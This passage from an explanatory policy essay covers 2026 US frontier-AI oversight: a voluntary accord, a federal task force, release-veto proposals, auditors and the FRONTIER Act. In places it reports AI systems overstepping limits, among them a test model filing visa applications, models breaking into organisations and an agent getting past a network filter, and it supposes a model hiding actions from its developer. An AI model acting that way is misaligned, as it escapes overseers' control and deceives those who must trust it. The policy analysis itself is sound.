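2. **An internal checking team.** Its members make sure that the controls and monitoring work, and fix them if they don't. They might set up an agent to attack the filter, find the gap and close it.
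3. **An outside auditor.** An independent auditor assesses whether the controls are working properly. It might discover that the internal team tested the filter once in the spring and never again.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal team and the auditor. If managers wanted to continue training with a broken filter, the directors could object.

This structure is sensible because each layer can catch mistakes the previous one missed. It also covers training, which the June interventions largely left out. The voluntary commitments of 2023 did not include a board committee to hear about failures.

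The accord doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, though. As under the state laws, a company that set itself a very lenient limit could pass every check and still sell a dangerous model, because the auditor would be checking whether the controls work as the company intended.

None of the four layers empowers a public authority to act on the auditor's findings. Trump calls the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It suggests that turning the promises into law may make sense "over time".

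The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set the standards that the accord leaves open. Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and private plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

### A task force with a deadline

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They are supposed to consult companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure.

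The group adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The report should arrive around 12 February 2027. The president's science advisers will contribute a study of three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The last area could include some of the hardest questions about frontier AI, such as whether developers can control their models at all.

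The leaders did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, but they did divide up some practical work. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross will run a working group on the accord, and Michael will build a system for developers to report security breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

They also warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports or inadequate fixes. The warning came after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, which was the first case the group took up. An early-warning system could be useful because the three state laws define reportable incidents narrowly, and a federal office could learn of near misses before anyone is hurt.

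But the leaders haven't said what they would do to a company that reports late, or which law would let them do it. Developers must also send the reports to Michael, who cited Anthropic's statements to the press as evidence that the company was a security risk. An engineer who finds an embarrassing failure has to wonder whether the government will treat a prompt report as responsible behaviour or as an admission of fault. A company may report more readily if the rules set out the consequences in advance.

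### Did acting quickly reduce the risk?

Defenders of the June interventions can point out that a dedicated law might have been too slow. Congress had not passed one, and the EU's step-by-step enforcement could easily take months. The Commerce Department got two models offline at once. It restored one to selected organisations after 14 days and lifted all controls after 18, so the emergency power did not become permanent.

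Even Ball, one of the sharpest critics of these measures, considers the security concerns legitimate and says the administration was right that somebody had to act. He blames people inside and outside the government who had spent the previous year playing down catastrophic risk. On this account, officials improvised because they had not prepared, and improvising was better than doing nothing.

That explains why the government acted and why it allowed access in stages, but it doesn't establish that anyone was safer afterwards. If Fable 5 had a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster in any month on sale, the chance of avoiding one for those 18 days would have been almost 99 percent without any intervention. The lack of a disaster is therefore very weak evidence that the directive prevented one.

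Better evidence would be a test showing that the models were dangerous on 12 June and that improved safeguards had made them safer by 30 June. The government has not published one, and its own testers seem to have had little influence on the decision. Public evidence doesn't show whether the analysis that Lutnick mentioned found and fixed something serious or reassured officials about a model that had been acceptable from the start.

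The delay also had drawbacks. If a developer earns most of a model's revenue in the first four months after release, 19 days offline take up about 16 percent of that time. Ball adds that developers need experience with large numbers of real users to improve their safeguards, and that defenders need wide access to benefit from new models. A bank on the list of trusted organisations could use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in its own software from 26 June, while a hospital not on the list had to wait.

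The need to act quickly is an even less convincing defence of the Pentagon's designation. The Pentagon had worked with the same restrictions since 2024, and it gave itself six months to phase Claude out. The outbreak of war made reliability more important, but six more months of use would have been reckless if officials had believed that Anthropic might sabotage their systems at any moment.

### Was it licensing without rules?

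Ball wrote in late June, before the government lifted the controls, that the country had acquired a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew. He thought even the officials running it did not know them. Without a standard, companies could not design a model to comply. He expected the government to refuse every request to release a model at least as capable as Mythos until it had a standard.

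Much of what happened fits his description. Lutnick spoke of approving a model, the government decided which organisations could use Mythos 5, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 without receiving a legal order. If these decisions followed a consistent test, the companies' customers could not find out what it was, so an organisation left off the list could not show that it met the criteria.

But Ball's prediction of a long standstill was wrong. The controls ended within days of his essay, GPT-5.6 reached a wider market, and developers released several stronger models in the autumn. His upcoming job at OpenAI may have made him too pessimistic. His complaint about secrecy still holds, though, because officials who can quickly grant approval without giving reasons have as much discretion as officials who keep refusing it.

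Calling the government's decisions arbitrary is a stronger charge than calling them secret. Some criteria for dangerous capabilities probably have to stay classified, since attackers could use published criteria to work out what to try. Showing that the decisions were arbitrary would require two models with similar risks that the government treated differently for no good reason. Although the government gave Anthropic a directive and OpenAI only a request, a request may have been enough to achieve the same result because OpenAI had not yet fully launched GPT-5.6, while Anthropic's models were already in use.

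The public record doesn't support the conclusion that the June directive was another punishment of Anthropic. Lin found retaliation in the Pentagon's case, but her ruling did not concern the directive. The government also restricted OpenAI in June, and it restored Anthropic's models after working with the company. Political favour could still have influenced the choice of trusted organisations, and the record doesn't show how officials chose them.

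Publishing more would settle some of this without revealing secrets. The government could state what kind of danger it saw, the legal basis for its order, when the order would expire and what kind of evidence would end it sooner. It could withhold the dangerous details from the public and let a judge with a security clearance see them. Whether Congress should give an agency a standing power to block models is a separate question, but officials could have explained the June decisions under existing law.

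Courts gave little protection because they could not act much faster than the government did. Judge Lin issued a temporary order against the blacklisting about two and a half weeks after Anthropic sued, which is quick for a court. The D.C. Circuit took a month to refuse similar relief. If Anthropic had sued over the Fable 5 controls on 12 June and a judge had ruled as quickly as Lin, the first ruling would have come at about the time the government lifted the controls.

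## Should a public agency be able to block a release?

The June interventions gave the US government something close to a veto over new models, without a law to govern it. LawAI, a legal think tank, considers this kind of improvisation a serious problem even when the resulting decision is justified, and wants legislation as soon as possible. A law on release approval would have to specify which models need approval, who tests them, what counts as failing, how long testing may take, who makes the decision and how a developer can appeal.

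The idea predates the events of 2026. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) considered requiring licences, as in other high-risk industries, if models began to pose a severe enough threat to public safety. A developer would need a licence to deploy a new frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop one. *Frontier AI Regulation* warns that deployment licences alone may be inadequate, partly because someone could steal or leak a model before its release.

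### What the 2026 proposals would do

OpenAI's June blueprint would have CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it has the staff and expertise. Eight days later Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, which would let the government "block or deter" dangerous deployments. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* in August. On 10 November Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. None of these plans had become law by early December.

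| Proposal | Models covered | Who tests | Can the government stop a release? | Deadline for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blueprint | The most capable, with no figure given | CAISI | No | Set by law; the developer may release if CAISI misses it |
| Anthropic framework | Above 10²⁵ training operations, from developers with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | The developer, then an independent evaluator | Yes, but mostly after release | None before release |
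| ARI framework | Above 10²⁶ operations, from developers that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year | Government examiners | Yes, through binding standards and emergency orders | None stated |
| American AI Security Act | Powerful foundation models, under Commerce Department rules | The NSA | Yes, by attaching conditions | 30 days, plus 30 more; the developer may release if the government misses it |

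These rules differ in how they would treat a model that gives a novice a 15 percent chance of succeeding with a biological weapon, even with its safeguards on.

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would report the 15 percent and might recommend tighter filters. The developer would have to publish the finding and its response, and could then release the model unchanged. Khan compares this to a well-funded government red team combined with a disclosure rule. She thinks this would work for most risks but not for catastrophes, because a lawsuit can't undo one.

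Under the Gottheimer-Lawler bill, the tighter filters would generally become a condition of release. In CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*, Gottheimer says he wants the government to tell a developer "This is OK" or "Make these changes". But the NSA would check only whether a model helps with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so a model that deceived its developer could pass. A separate bill from the two congressmen would have NIST write standards for controlling AI agents.

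Anthropic's framework takes a longer route:

1. The developer tests the model, releases it and publishes a system card.
2. An independent evaluator reviews the developer's latest risk report, which covers all its main models, and says whether it agrees with the conclusions.
3. A government agency checks for four violations: missing documents, an evaluator who was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, an evaluator who got too little time or access, or a finding that the models pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.
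4. If it finds one, the agency can seek a fine, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

The 15 percent model should trigger the last violation, but only if the developer or the evaluator reports the risk as significant. One of the framework's optional safeguards would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, Amodei compares his approach to the testing of cars, aeroplanes and drugs. His approach is less strict than drug regulation, because a new drug can't go on sale until a regulator approves it, while this model could be on sale before the evaluator has looked at it.

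ARI would have a regulator set minimum standards for every developer's safety framework. If the regulator set the limit for novices at 5 percent, releasing the model would break a binding rule, whatever limit the company preferred. If no standard covered the danger, senior officials could issue an emergency order. ARI's plan goes furthest in letting the government decide how much risk to tolerate, although ARI doesn't propose a number either.

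### Two companies' later positions

In October Anthropic pitched a draft bill to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

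Anthropic says the draft represents its June proposals, but the word "imminent" makes it narrower. The company mentioned imminent risk in June only as a reason to act faster, whereas the October draft makes it a condition for acting at all. Officials might struggle to show that the 15 percent model posed an imminent risk if they knew of nobody planning an attack, and by the time they knew, it might be too late to stop one. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

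The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. In June, Anthropic said Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as its framework. On a strict reading, the October draft fails that condition, though it would give the federal government a power that no state has.

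OpenAI has moved in the other direction, but not clearly as far as supporting a veto. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on the company's behalf for mandatory national rules and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He did not say that an agency should enforce those standards by blocking a model, and he pointed back to the June blueprint, which rules that out. But he wrote that OpenAI expected to support serious bills even if it would have designed them differently. The Senate may test that expectation. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators want the bill to create a power to block models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and displace state AI laws.

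### When the test is wrong

The usefulness of a veto depends on how accurately the agency can test models. Suppose developers release 20 frontier models a year, of which 2 are dangerous, and the government's test catches 80 percent of dangerous models but wrongly fails 10 percent of safe ones. On average, the agency would block 1.6 dangerous models and 1.8 of the 18 safe ones, and 0.4 dangerous models would pass. More than half of the blocked models would be safe, even though the test is fairly accurate.

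If the agency has a single team that needs a month for each model, it can test only 12 a year, and the law lets the other 8 go ahead when the deadline passes. If the agency picks the 12 at random, they include 1.2 dangerous models on average, and 0.24 of those pass the test. The untested models include another 0.8, so 1.04 dangerous models reach the public. That is more than two and a half times as many as when the agency tests everything.

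| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked or kept waiting |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 2 | 0 |
| Agency tests all 20 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Agency tests 12, and the other 8 go ahead | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| Agency tests 12, and the other 8 wait | 0.24 | 8.28 |
| Agency tests all 20, and any model that fails can take a second test | 0.72 | 0.18 |

Making the untested models wait is much safer, but it holds up about seven safe models because the government is short of staff. Khan suggests either giving the agency enough money to test everything or replacing automatic permission with a limited extension. The Gottheimer-Lawler bill has such an extension, but the developer can still release the model once the extension runs out. A cheaper improvement is to test the most worrying models first. If both dangerous models were among the 12 tested, only 0.4 dangerous models would pass on average, the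 same as if the agency had tested all 20.

The last row shows the effect of an appeal that lets a developer ask for a second test and release the model if it passes. Nearly all of the wrongly blocked models are then released, but the number of dangerous models released also rises, from 0.4 to 0.72, because each gets a second chance to pass. This assumes that the two tests make independent mistakes. If the second team uses the same methods as the first, the appeal will lead to fewer additional releases of both safe and dangerous models.

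The value of a veto also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only 1 release in 200 were dangerous, the same test would block about 25 safe models for each dangerous one. Suppose a dangerous model carries a 1 percent chance of damage on the scale of Covid-19, which Karnofsky put at $13.8 trillion. Blocking it would save $138 billion on average. If blocking a safe model costs $5 billion, blocking 25 costs $125 billion, almost as much as the veto saves. If 1 model in 10 is dangerous, as in the original example, the veto is easily worth having.

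### Delay and its price

If a developer earns back most of a model's cost in about four months, a 30-day review that stretches to 60 days could take up half of that period. But a developer loses sales mainly when a rival releases first. If every leading developer has to wait 60 days, none falls behind the others because of the rule, and some of the pressure to rush goes away. Officials could also start testing while the company is still finishing its own checks. The wait would still hurt customers, and it would hurt American developers if foreign rivals did not have to wait.

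Dean Ball of Hyperdimensional raises a bigger economic worry. Companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI services to the whole world. If the government allowed only about a hundred companies to buy the newest models, much of that capacity would go unused, and Ball thinks a market panic would be plausible. This is a serious objection to June's open-ended limits, but a much weaker one to a test with a published standard and a deadline.

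### Who can afford approval, and who writes the test

Requiring approval may also protect large companies from small ones. Khan describes OpenAI's audit and evaluation duties as a "tollbooth" that a start-up would reach just as it tried to join the leaders. Axios expected Anthropic's plan to bring new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Fortune (2026) described similar suspicions after OpenAI asked California for stricter rules in August.

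Proposals usually exempt smaller developers, but they draw the line in different places. If a start-up has $30 million in revenue and spends $150 million to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, it would have to follow ARI's rules but not Anthropic's. Exempting it helps competition, but a model that could help a novice build a weapon is just as dangerous when it comes from a small company. Having the government pay for the tests would be a better way to help, because the start-up would face a delay but not a large bill.

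Computing thresholds also get out of date. As training methods improve, a developer needs less computation to reach the same capability, so a fixed threshold gradually lets dangerous models through. Anthropic and ARI both want the government to review their thresholds and perhaps to define covered models by capability in future. Defining them by capability is difficult because someone has to test a model before they know whether the law requires a test.

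Industry can influence the standard as well as the threshold, especially if CAISI develops its tests with the companies, as OpenAI proposes. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark for automated AI research also defines what counts as dangerous, and that a neutral law built on industry-written benchmarks would in effect be an industry regime.

ARI tries to limit this influence by letting developers contribute to the standards but not write them. It would also forbid the regulator from accepting a lower margin of safety than in the previous cycle. But the regulator would base the standards partly on what developers already promise in public, so a company that expects its promises to become permanent law for everyone has a reason to promise less. ARI responds that the regulator can set a standard above current industry practice, but the regulator would need enough expertise to defend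 that standard against the companies.

### Misuse of the veto

Officials who can block a dangerous model can also try to block a model from a company they dislike. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, so this possibility is not remote.

Anthropic's framework includes protections for developers. The agency might have to sue before imposing a penalty, and a developer could challenge the penalty in a fast-track court case. Models with equivalent capabilities would have to meet the same standards. The October draft would go further and forbid any other federal department or official to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Such a law would limit the government's power as well as grant it, which is a good argument for passing one. The government intervened repeatedly in 2026 without a statutory veto, so refusing to create one does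 not guarantee that officials will leave developers alone.

These protections can slow the veto. If the government had to wait two and a half weeks for permission to stop a model, as Anthropic did for Lin's first order, millions of people could keep using it during that time. Anthropic's June framework therefore suggests allowing temporary measures when a catastrophe is imminent. These measures would end after a set period unless a court upheld them.

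Under ARI's proposal, such an emergency order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force while the court made a quick decision, but would lapse if the court missed a fixed deadline. To uphold it, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI's design suits an emergency better than Anthropic's October draft, because a company can recover from three days offline, while a catastrophe may do the public permanent harm. The statute should also forbid officials from issuing a new order every 72 hours on the same evidence.

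Courts are less useful when officials allow a partial release. Ball argues that bad outcomes are much more likely if only a few organisations have the most capable AI, because those organisations will probably be powerful already and may include the government. Early access for defenders can still be sensible, but an approval law should require officials to publish how they choose the early users and when everyone else will get the model.

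### Models that never leave the company

Even a perfect release test would not have covered the cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, or the training run in which an OpenAI agent got past a network filter.

Release is still the right moment to check for some dangers. A novice who wants help with a weapon can't get it from a model that only the developer's staff can use, so blocking the release removes most of that risk. Blocking does much less to address theft of the weights or loss of control, which can happen before release, and almost nothing to address automated AI research.

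The last problem is that a developer can use a model internally before the agency has reviewed it. Imagine that a developer finishes model A on 1 January and immediately uses it for research. It submits A for approval on 1 May, and the agency approves it on 31 May. By 15 May, however, the company has used A to finish a stronger model, B, and is already using B to help build C. When the agency approves A, it has not seen the company's best model. If the agency had refused, customers could not have used A, but the company could have continued working with A, B and C.

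A strict release rule could give a company more reason to keep its best model to itself and use it to develop the next one, if the government places no limits on internal use. The public and the regulator would then see less of the most advanced systems.

Lehane writes that fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems drive successive generations on their own, isn't happening yet. But he says AI agents can now do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. OpenAI has introduced a compulsory alignment test for its Astra model before using it more widely inside the company. A release rule lacks this kind of check on internal use, but OpenAI runs the test and decides whether Astra has passed.

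The proposals differ widely on internal use. OpenAI's blueprint would require periodic assessments by CAISI-certified organisations, covering internal deployments, security and progress towards self-improvement. CAISI would receive the findings but could not stop anything. At least as MeriTalk describes it, the Gottheimer-Lawler bill ties its review to deployment plans and barely addresses research use before then.

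Anthropic's framework would require a risk report at least every six months. The report would cover models available to outsiders and any "substantially riskier" models the company uses internally. If the company began using such a model the day after publishing a report, it might not have to describe the model for almost six months. Anthropic accepts that reports may have to become more frequent if progress speeds up. It does not say plainly whether a court could stop a model the company uses only for its own research.

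ARI closes the gap most directly by defining "deployment" to include a company's own use. Its standards would apply wherever people use a model, and an emergency order could halt training or internal use as well as a public release.

An agency could instead approve each model before staff start using it, or license its development, as Anderljung and colleagues suggested. But there may be too many models to test. If developers use five models internally for each one they release, 20 releases a year mean 100 internal deployments, and an agency that can test 12 models a year would reach about one in eight. A model also changes throughout its training, so officials would have to decide which version to test. And if no staff could use a model before approval, the people looking for its faults would have to wait too, which is why Anthropic's own 14-day pause exempts safety research.

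### Regulating the developer instead

Ball would avoid the counting problem by making the company the subject of the law. He gives five reasons:

- Companies produce many models, often, and it is hard to say where one ends and the next begins.
- A threshold based on a model's computation gets out of date as training becomes more efficient.
- Some of the danger comes from models that the public never gets to use.
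- Future models may keep learning, so their weights could change every day and differ from one user to another.
- Much depends on the company's own decisions, such as who can overrule the safety staff, and a test of the model can't examine those.

The fourth reason could eventually make today's release tests unworkable. If a model's weights changed every night, the version being tested would be a month out of date by the end of a 30-day review. An agency could still inspect the rules the company follows when allowing a model to change.

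ARI describes what this kind of regulation might involve. A government team would supervise each developer continuously, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. The team would check whether the company follows its safety framework and whether the framework is good enough. Every three months, the company would file confidential figures on how far it has automated its research, including the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of the results that people review. It would have to report a major change within four business days.

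Suppose a developer's AI systems use 20 percent of its research computing without direct human involvement, and staff check half of the results. Six weeks later, the systems use 45 percent, and staff check only one result in twenty. No new model is ready for release, so an agency that reviews releases would have no reason to visit. Under ARI's plan, the company would have to report the change within days, and officials could ask why it had reduced checking as its systems were doing more.

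These figures alone can't show whether the company is safe. Staff might check only 5 percent of the results but choose the right ones, or check half without understanding them. ARI also asks whether the reviewers have enough time and information, and whether they can intervene before the company builds on a result. Someone still has to judge the answers, and there is no agreed method for that, as with loss of control.

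Continuous supervision also has drawbacks. Officials who work inside a company for years may come to adopt its views, which is why ARI wants to rotate them and restrict their moves to jobs in the industry. They would also see many trade secrets. A well-run company can still train a dangerous model, so an inspector who looks only at procedures might miss a danger that a simple test would reveal.

That is a reason to test models as well. ARI points out that each method can expose failures that the other misses. A test can show that a model has crossed a danger threshold and that the company did nothing about it, while an inspection can show that the company skipped a test. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted by Biometric Update, similarly wants reports of harm after release to supplement the tests before deployment, since some problems appear only once people use a system.

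A government can regulate developers without having the power to block a release. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft law, the Great American AI Act, that Ball considers very close to his own proposal. Large developers would have to publish frameworks covering, among other things, their decisions about internal use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the draft relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto over release. A company could have kept using a dangerous model for its research even after an auditor found that it was doing so.

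ARI's plan would give the government access to developers and the power to halt their work. Of the proposals here, it comes closest to covering the whole period from training to release. It also requires the most of the government, which would have to keep expert teams at several developers, write the standards and defend its emergency orders in court within days. All of these powers would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed them.

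## Can licensed private auditors do the checking?

The federal government has struggled to keep a single small testing office led and staffed, so it might not be able to carry out ARI's plan. It could instead license private bodies to check the developers, and use its limited expertise to check those bodies. California will license such organisations under SB 813, but no developer has to hire one. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire one.

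### Regulation as a service

The idea comes largely from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) starts from two problems. The first, the "technical deficit", is that legislatures and regulators can't turn legal requirements into technical ones fast enough. The second, the "democratic deficit", is that if industry writes the technical standards instead, private companies make value judgements that belong to the public.

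Under their proposal, the government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators that can deliver it. Companies have to buy regulatory services from one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete to find better methods, and any that doesn't deliver the outcome loses its licence.

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) applies the model to commercial drones, whose AI systems an attacker might fool with specially designed inputs. A government could decide to tolerate, for example, one crash per million flights, and let each private regulator work out how to test the drones. Officials would soon know which regulators were effective by counting crashes.

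Clark worked at OpenAI when he co-wrote that paper, so the idea comes partly from the industry it would govern. It also depends on the government watching the private regulators closely. *What are regulatory markets?* (2020), a summary by Hadfield's former institute, the Schwartz Reisman Institute, emphasises that officials would need a formal, public procedure for this.

Dean Ball of Hyperdimensional proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer that joined a licensed body and met its standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Members would lose that protection if the body lost its licence, so developers would have a reason to avoid lax bodies. Victims would lose some of their right to sue. That matters little for a catastrophe, since no developer could pay for the damage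 anyway, but it matters a lot for smaller harms. California's legislature removed a similar protection from SB 813 before passing it.

### Following a framework and having a good one

Checking that a company follows its safety framework is a different job from judging whether the framework is any good.

An auditor checking compliance would pass the lenient company that set its limit for novices at 50 percent, because the company kept to that limit. Someone assessing adequacy would ask whether 50 percent is defensible and whether the tests missed anything, and should fail the company.

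Compliance is easier to audit than adequacy. To check compliance, the auditor compares what the company promised with what it did, and two competent auditors should usually agree. To judge adequacy, the auditor needs to know how dangerous the model is and how much danger is acceptable. Nobody elected the auditor to set that limit, so a law that requires adequacy has to set it.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

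Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires both kinds of checking and sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers listed above it in this table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
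| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; report on the risks of internal use; hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation to assess adequacy at least every six months |

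A company has to meet both the revenue threshold and the spending threshold to reach a higher tier. A developer that spent $15 billion on AI but had only $30 million in AI sales would be in the lowest tier and need no framework or auditor. This could happen with a company that keeps its best models to itself and uses them to build better ones. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

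In other ways the bill is stricter than the state laws. The theft of a model's weights or any loss of control would count as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which might rule out the lenient company's 50 percent limit.

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the verification organisations. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and explain which tests and methods they would use. An organisation could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, if it lost its independence, or if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. In the last case, it could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer never made.

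An assessment would go like this:

1. The organisation examines the developer's unredacted records, systems and staff, including how the company uses its models internally. It sends its report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer can't soften it first.
2. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations.
3. The organisation has another seven days to say whether that would be enough.
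4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer files its response and the organisation's opinion with Commerce, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If the organisation later learns something that undermines its conclusions, it has seven days to report it. The under secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time.

The organisation would judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has anticipated benefits of $300 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing damage on the scale of Covid-19, which is an expected harm of $138 billion. The model would pass. A $1 billion filter that halved the risk would prevent $69 billion in expected harm, but the bill's definition wouldn't require it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk.

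If a second organisation put the chance of disaster at 3 percent, the expected harm would be $414 billion and the same model would fail. The developer chooses which organisation to hire, so it has a reason to choose the first. Congress would have told the assessors what to compare but left them to supply every number, which brings back some of the democratic deficit. Commerce could reduce the problem by setting minimum requirements for assessments.

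### When the assessor says no

A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond to a report. But the bill doesn't clearly require it to make the changes the report recommends. It leaves Commerce to write rules on when corrective action is required. If those rules were weak, a developer could respond to every report on time and publish the unfavorable opinion without making the recommended changes.

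Fathom (2026), the group Ball is affiliated with, welcomed the bill but noticed this gap. It wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

The powers are much stronger once a catastrophe is imminent. A verification organisation that found such a danger would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. During that time, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds, but the developer could demand a hearing at Commerce. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

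Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could keep a model offline for more than twice as long as the June export controls did, without having to persuade a judge. ARI's emergency orders would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. The FRONTIER Act's longer period gives officials more time to investigate a real danger, but also to punish a company they dislike.

To limit this, the bill makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But the limit applies only to restrictions imposed for that reason. Officials might get around it by citing another national security concern in an export-control directive, and it wouldn't stop the Pentagon from issuing a designation based on a supplier's reliability.

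### From the June draft to Trahan's rewrite

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. In that version, CAISI would have licensed the verification organisations, and every large frontier developer would have had to hire one to check compliance and adequacy, according to a summary from Trahan's office. The July bill moved licensing to the new under secretary, limited the adequacy assessments to very large developers and added the emergency orders. It lacks the whistleblower protections that the Future of Privacy Forum found in the June draft.

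The July bill also narrowed pre-emption. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the June draft would have displaced, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models. The July bill pre-empts state laws on only three subjects connected with catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that the clause is aimed at the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

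The July clause has no end date, which some of its critics seem to have missed. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate on 1 December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia attacked the bill's three-year pre-emption and called three years "a lifetime in AI". His objection applies more strongly to a clause with no end date.

Pre-emption would also begin before the federal duties that replace the state laws. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the states would lose their powers in these areas that day. Commerce would have until late August to set up a system for receiving incident reports, and large developers would have until March 2028 to publish frameworks and hire auditors. The adequacy assessments would begin a year after Commerce licensed the first organisation able to take on a client, or never if no suitable organisation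 applied.

Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. On 19 November she released an outline under which federal law would become a minimum standard and stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of work in which AI systems help to build their successors. She had not released the full text by the end of November, and Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites Politico's coverage.

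It isn't always obvious which of two laws is stricter. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor under Illinois law but not under the July bill. A developer with only $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would need one under the July bill but not in Illinois. Someone would have to decide whether Illinois's audit law survives as a whole, in part or not at all. The tech industry argues for a single standard so that companies don't have to guess which rules apply.

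Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December. The bill does not appear to have left committee, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, which helps Trahan's version, but President Trump could still veto it.

### Evaluators by invitation

Developers can give outsiders access without a new law. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to accept embedded evaluators. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can see things that a tester with two weeks' access to a finished model can't, such as how a model behaves during training or how managers respond to a warning from their own staff.

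Outsiders can't easily tell how much these evaluators could see by early December. Zvi judged in November that the companies had given them less than the full access they had promised. METR has at least examined Anthropic's internal data on how fast the company's models are improving, and its estimate became public. It is unclear whether OpenAI's evaluators have had comparable access, or whether either company allows its evaluators to publish findings it dislikes.

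An evaluator's right to publish could matter more than a place to work inside the company. For example, an evaluator might find that a model hid its actions from its developer in 3 of 200 trials, and the company might call the trials unrealistic and ask for another month. If the company can veto publication, outsiders learn nothing during that month and may never see the result. If it can also end the arrangement at any time, the evaluator faces the same pressure to leave out a weak result as a public institute with voluntary access. The FRONTIER Act would protect a verification organisation from a veto by having its report go directly to the government. It would protect the organisation less well from the pressure to leave out results, because the developer could hire a different one next time.

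Rotating evaluators, as ARI would rotate government supervisors, would help keep them independent, but each newcomer would need months to learn how the company works.

### A regulator run by the industry

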